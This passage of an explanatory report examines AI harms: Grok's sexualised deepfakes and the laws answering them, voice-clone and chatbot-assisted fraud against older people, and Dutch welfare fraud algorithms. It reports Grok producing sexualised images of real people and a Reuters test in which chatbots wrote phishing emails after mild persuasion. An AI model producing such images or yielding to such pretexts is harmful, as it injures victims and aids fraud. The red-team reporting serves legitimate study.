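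Platforms can also block known images by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes, so victims don't have to report every copy. This does little against an image generator, because each new version of the picture has a different fingerprint.

### AI-generated child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law. A change this large almost certainly reflects a real increase in production, though production may not have risen 260-fold, because the count depends partly on where analysts look.

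In January 2026, the charity also reported sexualised images of girls who appeared to be 11 to 13. It could confirm that the images were criminal, but the claim to have made them with Grok came from users of a dark-web forum.

Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the main American clearinghouse, are harder to interpret. It received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while screening AI training data. Amazon's reports mostly concerned existing material rather than new images made with AI.

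Synthetic images can harm real children. Offenders can use a real child's face, or train a model on photographs of past abuse to produce new pictures of the same victim. Investigators may also lose time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Laws can apply to the person who asks for an image, the platform that carries it or the company that makes the tool. They also differ in whether they apply before or after an image is published.

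| Law or action | Whom it binds | Before or after publication | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Platform | Both | Ofcom's case open in October 2026 |
| UK offence of creating or requesting intimate images | User | Before | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Both | No decision by 3 December 2026 |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Toolmaker and professional users | Before | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
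| US Take It Down Act | Person who publishes; platform | After, though it also covers threats to publish | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| California's order to stop | Toolmaker | Both | Letter sent in January 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | Toolmaker and platform | After | Filed on 23 November 2026 |

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to stop people encountering them, and remove them swiftly when it learns of them. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October. By then, X had fixed a fault that showed some pornography to users who had not proved their age, a problem not directly linked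 to the Grok reports. Ofcom made no finding about X's duties to children.

The Act has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. If a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic or other users can see it through the service. For pornography, the Act requires the service to check users' ages, which does not protect the person in the picture. The new criminal offence covers the user who requests an image, but not the company whose tool makes it. Britain's data protection regulator may be able to act against that company, and is investigating both X and xAI.

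The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that can choose which products to assess can leave out dangerous ones. X has also made outside checks harder. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexual deepfakes on the network, a problem that goes well beyond Grok.

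The EU's new ban, added to its AI Act, applies before an image is made. Companies may not supply tools made to generate child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or image generators that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not bind people who use AI privately, so punishing them is left to national criminal law. The ban covers images of intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of Grok's bikini pictures may fall outside it. The amendment that created the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

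Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs this ban or should simply enforce its existing rules. Enforcement has been slow, but the ban does extend those rules. The Digital Services Act regulates what happens on X, while the ban also covers pictures that someone makes in private. It will help only if regulators enforce it faster than they have enforced the older law.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop creating and distributing such images. The state must go to court to enforce a letter of this kind. Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer-protection law, arguing that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large.

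### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

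This would have given Grok's victims the legal leverage that only copyright complaints had in the Michigan experiment, but the removal duty began four months after the episode. The law also mostly covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would not have qualified. The criminal offence does not fit the case neatly either, because the user asked for the image but Grok's account published it. Britain avoided this difficulty by making the request a crime.

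Grok produced an average of 190 sexualised images a minute during the episode, or about 550,000 in 48 hours, according to Engadget. A removal deadline can limit how long an image stays up, but even prompt removal happens after the image has appeared. Only limits on the generator can prevent images from appearing in such numbers.

### Objections to stricter rules

Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Stopping Grok from undressing strangers in pictures takes little away from public debate, but some measures do threaten free expression. Blocking all of X in Britain would cut off millions of people who never misused Grok from the site. Ofcom acknowledges this risk and says the law sets a high bar for blocking a site. A broad rule against any "sexualised" picture could also catch a cartoon of a politician in swimwear. A narrower rule would protect satire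 but leave out many of the images that humiliated women in January. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the criminal law narrow and expect companies to refuse more than the law forbids.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Take It Down Act invites false removal requests. A platform risks penalties if it leaves an unlawful image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a small site may delete whatever anyone complains about, including journalism or consensual adult material. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Supporters reply that a site can restore a wrongly deleted picture, whereas an intimate image left online may spread too widely to be removed. That risk justifies removing images first, but the people who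 posted them should still be able to appeal. US copyright law lets posters contest removals, and Congress could add a similar procedure here without delaying the initial removal.

Finally, anyone with a suitable computer can download an image model, remove its filters and run it at home, where no platform sees the requests. Rules for Grok won't stop determined offenders from doing this, and such models are a serious obstacle to controlling child abuse material in particular. Police and criminal law have to deal with those users. But most people who used Grok in January were probably not determined offenders. They used a button already in front of them, and output fell when X began to charge for it.

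## AI-assisted fraud against older people

Unlike most people who misused Grok, fraudsters usually run a business, and they will try another tool if the first one blocks their request. Most of their frauds predate these tools. Strangers phoned grandparents and pretended to be a grandchild in jail long before software could copy a voice. AI has made the impersonation more convincing and much cheaper to repeat.

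### What AI adds

A mother may now get a call in what sounds like her daughter's voice. A retired man may see a fake video of a famous investor recommending a fund. A widower may get affectionate messages every day, in perfect English, from someone who doesn't speak the language and is courting dozens of other people. Bad spelling is no longer a useful warning sign. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports that investment scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the person receiving it.

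### From a phone call to a $15,000 loss

On 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. According to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said the authorities had taken her phone, so calling it seemed pointless. A man then came on the line, claimed to be the daughter's lawyer and asked for bail money. Brightwell withdrew $15,000 in cash, put it in a box as he instructed, and gave it to a driver who came to her house.

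A second caller told her that the unborn baby had died and that the family would not sue if she paid again. The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell* puts this demand at $46,000, apparently in Australian dollars (about US$30,000). Her grandson then got her real daughter, who had been fine the whole time, on the phone.

The family suspects that the scammers copied the voice from videos on social media. This is plausible but unproven, and the AI Incident Database, which reproduces WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), calls the voice "purportedly" cloned. Only a recording of the call could settle whether it was, since strangers have fooled many parents by sobbing on the phone without using any software. Brightwell herself has no doubt, because she says she knows her daughter's cry.

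### Whether people can hear the difference

In experiments, people are bad at telling an AI voice clone from the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that some clips might be AI. When a pair contained a clone and a real recording of the person it copied, listeners thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that mistake with only 11% of pairs of similar-sounding strangers, so listeners weren't just answering "same person" every time. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real and spotted the clones 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

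*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower figure with 1,290 listeners, who mistook a cloned voice for the original speaker's 59% of the time. But those listeners matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, so the clones were nearly as convincing as real recordings.

People have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening test with newer systems and 1,768 participants. Accuracy on fake voices fell only slightly, from 73% to 71%, though it was just 61% for voices from commercial services. Accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. Older people who are more suspicious of callers are safer from scammers, but they are also more likely to hang up on a relative with a real emergency.

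None of these experiments is much like Brightwell's call. The listeners were calm and mostly young, and they generally didn't know the speakers personally. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a partner or close friend may be harder to fool. The evidence is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time.

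Recognising AI speech probably gets harder with age. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* found that middle-aged and older adults were worse at it than younger ones, even in sentences where they had understood every word. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age, but their listeners were 35 on average.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam-call scripts, and listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. I would not rely much on that number, since the study had only 22 listeners and used generic AI voices rather than clones.

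 The two human speakers were also reading from a script, which may have made them sound artificial.

Listening more carefully is a poor defence against cloned voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training did not help people tell fake voices from real ones. It is safer to hang up and ring the relative's usual number, or to ask for a word the family agreed on in advance. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), an expert recommends having such a word. Both checks work however good the clone is, provided that a frightened person remembers to use them.

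### The Reuters phishing test

Phishing messages try to get people to click a harmful link or give away private information. In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested whether chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people and whether the emails would work. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes how the reporters produced several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. The 108 volunteers, from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three of the nine, and anyone who clicked a link landed on a page that explained the study.

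*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 older volunteers, or 11% of those in the study, clicked on a phishing email. The team sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of them led to a click. Because the sample was small, the true share of volunteers who would click could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Clicking also doesn't cause a loss by itself, since a real victim would still have to hand over money or a password.

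The test included no human-written emails and no younger volunteers, so it can't show that AI makes phishing more effective or that older people are easier to fool. Earlier studies partly fill the first gap. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails designed by experts drew clicks from 69% to 79% of recipients, against 30% to 44% for GPT-4's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), emails by AI and by human experts each drew clicks from 54%, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Those recipients were not older people. If the 2024 result also holds for older people, AI gives a scammer emails little more persuasive than a skilled writer's but saves nearly all of the writer's time.

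### What older Americans lose, and AI's share

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to the FBI. They filed 201,266 complaints, and the average loss was $38,500. Investment fraud accounted for $3.5 billion of the total, fake technical support for $1 billion, and romance or similar confidence scams for $584 million.

The FBI tagged 3,143 of these complaints as related to AI. They accounted for $352.5 million in losses, or 4.5% of the total. The bureau did not publish this category for earlier years, so the figures can't be compared over time.

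The true share could be much higher, because victims may not notice that AI was used. The FBI argues that this is common, and points out that investment scams of all kinds took over $8 billion, while those tagged as AI took $632 million. But the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The tag may also cover some irrelevant cases, such as a fake fund that merely claimed to trade with AI. The figures show that AI played a reported part in a few hundred million dollars of losses, but not how much of the 59% rise it caused.

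Victims of all ages reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams like the call to Brightwell, less than 1% of the losses tagged as AI-related. Shame probably keeps some victims from reporting, but an older person still stands to lose far more to a long-running investment scam than to a call that uses a cloned voice.

### The people forced to run the scams

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, including $2.8 billion from people aged 60 and over. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that such groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

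Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border before he was freed in April 2025. He and two other former captives told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and write believable answers to victims' questions. OpenAI says it works to detect such misuse and cuts off accounts that break its rules.

The person typing to a lonely widower may have been trafficked and held captive by the same gang that is defrauding him. Translation software may widen the range of people gangs can exploit this way, since a captive no longer needs to speak the target's language. Closing an account can interrupt the fraud, but it doesn't free the person forced to use it.

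### Stopping a scam before the money moves

A chatbot's refusal is the earliest safeguard. The six chatbots that Reuters tested mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. The same request could also fail in one chat and succeed in the next. Google retrained Gemini after hearing the results, and other models have changed since 2025. The benefit of better training is limited, though, because a scam message can be identical to an honest one, as when a scammer posing as a grandchild asks for money in the same words the real grandchild might use.

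Companies that sell voice cloning are better placed to prevent this fraud because they can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. When Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, examined six cloning products in 2025, four had no technical check of consent, and users generally only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. In January 2024, a magician used one of those services, ElevenLabs, to imitate President Biden in calls telling Democrats not to vote in a primary. A company could fairly easily require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud before it clones their voice, though determined criminals could still use software they run themselves.

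Barrington and colleagues report that the consultant behind the Biden calls was fined $6 million and the telephone company that carried them $1 million. The US regulator has since ruled that automated calls with AI voices need the recipient's consent. These measures give telephone companies a reason to check their customers, but a criminal who calls a single victim from abroad is hard to find, and the call may not be automated.

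Many investment scams begin with an advertisement, which the company selling the space can check before it runs. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That projection includes things like illegal gambling as well as fraud. The documents also estimated that Meta's users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day. According to The American Bazaar, Meta says the documents "present a selective view".

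Meta's rule for banning advertisers is harder to defend. According to PPC Land, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters below that threshold. If those estimates were accurate, then for every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, Meta would have kept taking money from 90 fraudsters to avoid banning 10 honest businesses. It could instead have paused their advertisements and asked for proof of identity. Higher prices may deter some scammers, but they don't protect people who see the advertisements that still run.

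### Refunds in Britain and the United States

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Firms can withhold up to £100 of a refund unless the customer is vulnerable, and they can refuse customers who were especially careless.

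Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of the money lost. The PSR's own figure is 88%, which is higher because it counts only claims that qualify under the rules (PSR (2026) gives the total as £316 million over 18 months).

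The rule probably caused part of the fall. The five firms that had been receiving the most scam money, relative to their size, cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut it by at most 23%. We would expect this pattern if the threat of paying refunds made firms act, although firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Some of the fraud may also have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover and where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that was displaced fraud, it would cancel about half of the gain, though the two figures use different dating methods.

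There is no sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as banks had worried they would, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and it can't make people careless if they don't know about it. A fraud specialist quoted by Payment Expert (2026) complained that Britain has built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The evaluation, published five months later, suggests that the rule both refunds victims and prevents some fraud.

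US federal law generally requires banks to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but not payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making. Some banks voluntarily refund certain impostor scams. The US has no national refund rate to compare with Britain's. The 59% rise in older Americans' losses also can't be fairly compared with Britain's 21% fall, because the FBI's figure covers nearly every kind of internet crime.

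Copying the British rule would help many Americans, but less than the British results suggest. The rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and cryptocurrency was involved in $4.3 billion (56%) of the losses older Americans reported in 2025. It also leaves the cost with banks, while the platforms and telephone companies that carried the advertisements and calls pay nothing. The PSR says both industries need to do their part, and it plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. It also planned to consult formally on the refund rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

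Brightwell paid in cash, so even the British rule would not have covered her. Her bank's best chance to help was when she came to withdraw $15,000. British banks can now hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual, and some American states let banks delay payments by older customers. A fake emergency works by rushing the victim, and a day's wait would probably have given Brightwell's grandson time to ring her daughter. A delay does much less against a romance scam, where the victim may have had months to think and still wants to pay. Delays also annoy people who know what they are doing, and an age-based rule can be insulting.

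## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Many governments use software to look for fraud among people who claim benefits. The people harmed are often honest claimants whom the software flags by mistake. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam's welfare office later piloted a model that it had tested with unusual care, but abandoned it within months.

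### How a model chose which parents to check

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority handled claims. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks only some claims, and from 2013 to 2020 it used a risk classification model to help choose them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored each application for its risk of inaccuracy. A civil servant then reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why they scored high, and so had little chance of noticing a wrong score.

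The model's inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. It still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). A parent's score also rose if they were on a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That list mixed credible tips with unsubstantiated ones.

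Removing nationality from the model's inputs would not have made it neutral, because other inputs can correlate with nationality. The model also gave high scores to poor families. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes under €20,000. The tax authorities had a financial reason to check these families, because poorer parents get a larger benefit, but these families were also the least able to pay it back.

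The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This figure covers the tax authority's checks in general, so officials' choices may account for some of the difference.

### Why most flagged claimants can be honest

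When fraud is rare, most of the people a model flags can be honest, even if the model is unbiased. The same problem arises in searching for suicidal ChatGPT users. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones.

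| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged claimants (1,600 of 11,400) committed fraud. The model is still useful, because checking 11,400 claims at random would find only about 228 fraudulent ones, a seventh as many. A flag can therefore be a good reason to read a claim first, but it is weak evidence against the claimant. Asking for a receipt would take each of the 9,800 honest claimants about an hour, but if the office stops their benefits, some of them may lose their homes.

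### How suspicion turned into debt

For years, Dutch officials applied the childcare benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. For example, the benefit might cover €13,500 of a €15,000 annual childcare bill, leaving the parents to pay €1,500. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,000 of their share, the tax authority could demand the whole €13,500 back, even though the money had already gone to the nursery. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this approach until October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination for its rulings against victims.

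Officials made the rules harsher in practice by refusing the usual payment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence, and by deducting parents' debts from their other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes one family from whom the tax authority reclaimed or withheld large sums over eight years, partly by deducting money from their help with rent, health insurance and the cost of raising children. A court in The Hague found that these demands had built up until the family was in severe financial distress.

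The model helped decide which families officials looked at, and it selected a disproportionate number of poor and foreign families. It did not set the repayment rules or refuse anyone a payment plan. The compensation scheme covers benefits from as early as 2005, eight years before the model came into use, and it is unclear how many of the victims the model selected. The government uses five criteria about officials' conduct to judge whether they were biased against an individual parent, such as whether they stopped the benefit without an individual assessment or cut it over the slightest irregularity. None of the criteria mentions a risk score.

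If repayments had been proportionate, the biased selection would still have been unlawful, but it would have ruined far fewer people. The same repayment rules would also have ruined families that officials found without the model. Politicians and journalists share the blame. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that MPs and the press had created a hype about fraud.

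### How many were harmed, and how compensation has gone

The government at first expected several thousand victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400.

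Whether all of them were victims is in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven insiders and internal documents. Officials had recognised many parents as victims because they assumed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter they could answer. But records show that the authority did write to many of them, and government auditors confirmed this year that the records were accurate. If NRC is right, at least €600 million went to people who were not entitled to it.

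The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejects the report in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that a record of a standard letter doesn't show how the parent responded, and that a parent may qualify on other grounds. These are good reasons not to withdraw anyone's compensation because of the letters alone. But Palmen refuses to reassess the cases, because of the delay and distress it would cause, so she can't show that NRC's total is wrong.

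Officials have also wrongly rejected victims. Their quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. That is a third of all recognised victims, though some of these later decisions may be among those that NRC disputes.

Compensation has also been slow and expensive. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, but only about a quarter of that was basic compensation. The rest includes debt relief, payments to children and the cost of running the schemes. Courts had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding individual cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

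By then more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as lost income or a lost home. The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to faster routes. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of these routes, a foundation, was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needs to settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is likely to miss that target, and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

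Victims' children may wait longest for redress. The authorities took some of them into care, but it is hard to tell how often the debts were the reason. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of those files is not going ahead for now. On 25 November 2026, the court in The Hague held the state liable to the children in the family with the snowballing debts, because officials should have considered the children's interests as well as the mother's. But Blik op nieuws reports that the court called the case exceptional and warned that other victims' children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

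### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, that scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, got the model's code and test results from the city. According to its article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more real problems, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers.

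The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which was gender, ethnicity or nationality. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, took advice from academics and consultants, and described the project in the government's public Algoritmeregister. The model could not reject anyone by itself. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

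The model's weak point was its training data, which came from past investigations and so could teach it the prejudices of the caseworkers who had decided whom to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city then had to decide what counted as fair. The results for the original model show why this was difficult.

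| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both results are possible because the groups differed in the underlying data. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labeled "investigation worthy", against 47% of the Dutch. With such a difference, an imperfect model generally can't treat both groups equally on every measure. A more accurate model could narrow all the gaps, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the problem when it says that narrowing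 one gap inevitably widens another. But Amsterdam didn't have a more accurate model, and the 60% and 47% may reflect biased labels.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation was the harm it most wanted to spread evenly. It ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

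To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other cases. This nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other people.

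### What happened in the pilot

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every new application, and this time a flag had consequences. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose instead of falling, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. In late November the city announced it was shelving the model.

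The model had learned from data in which most people needed investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. The city could have raised the threshold fairly easily. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because a three-month pilot produces a limited number of wrong flags for each group, and Lighthouse gives no margins of error.

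The pilot's design was also flawed because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The city could have run the corrected model alongside the caseworkers and ignored its flags until it had compared the results. That would have given a fair comparison without investigating anyone because of a faulty model.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city consulted a council of welfare recipients before the pilot and that the council sharply criticised the project. The city went ahead anyway. Its bias tests checked whether wrongful investigations fell equally on different groups, which doesn't settle whether applicants should face such a system at all. A model that wrongly investigated twice as many people from every group would have passed the same tests. The council could only advise the city,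 so its objections did less to protect applicants than the pilot's results did.

Amsterdam's safeguards worked in the sense that they showed the city it should not use the model. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's corrected model had looked fair in earlier tests, so a city that stopped testing at that point would have kept using it in good faith. However, giving up the model did not make the welfare office fair, because it left screening to the caseworkers, who had themselves been harder on women.

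### What protects claimants now

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI ("System Risk Indication"). SyRI combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government would not reveal how the model worked, so the court could not check whether it discriminated. The judges held that the law violated the right to private life because it offered too little transparency and too few safeguards. They did not forbid fraud-detection software in general, and a more transparent system under a law with stronger safeguards might be upheld.

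The data protection authority has also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that it fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over the blacklist, which held 270,000 people. Together the fines total less than a thousandth of what the government has spent on compensation. Because they move public money from one part of the state to another, they probably deter less than they would at a private company. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the regulator warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms.

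European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. But a civil servant reviewed the flagged childcare claims, and investigators followed up Smart Check's flags, so neither system clearly made decisions alone. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. That ruling arguably covers cases where a civil servant receives a high score with no reasons attached.

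The EU's AI Act would require more of AI systems that public authorities use to grant, refuse or reclaim benefits, which it classes as "high-risk". Developers must examine their training data for bias, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must register the system and assess its effect on people's rights before they use it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment that banned nudification tools postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare.

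The delay matters most in places like Rotterdam, because Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily. The Act also largely lets the developer of a welfare system judge whether the system meets the requirements. An authority less willing than Amsterdam to abandon years of work might see the same results, adjust the threshold and continue with the system.

The Act also would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule that caused most of the harm to Dutch parents. That rule was relaxed through ordinary law, when the Council of State abandoned its strict reading in October 2019 and parliament let officials make exceptions for hardship in 2020.

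Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Their truthful reports of having no income then looked false, and the government told them to repay their benefits unless they could prove the reports were true. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

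The AI Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a European system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Claimants would have to rely on the older principle that a government must prove a debt before collecting it.

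## Uber and pay set by algorithm

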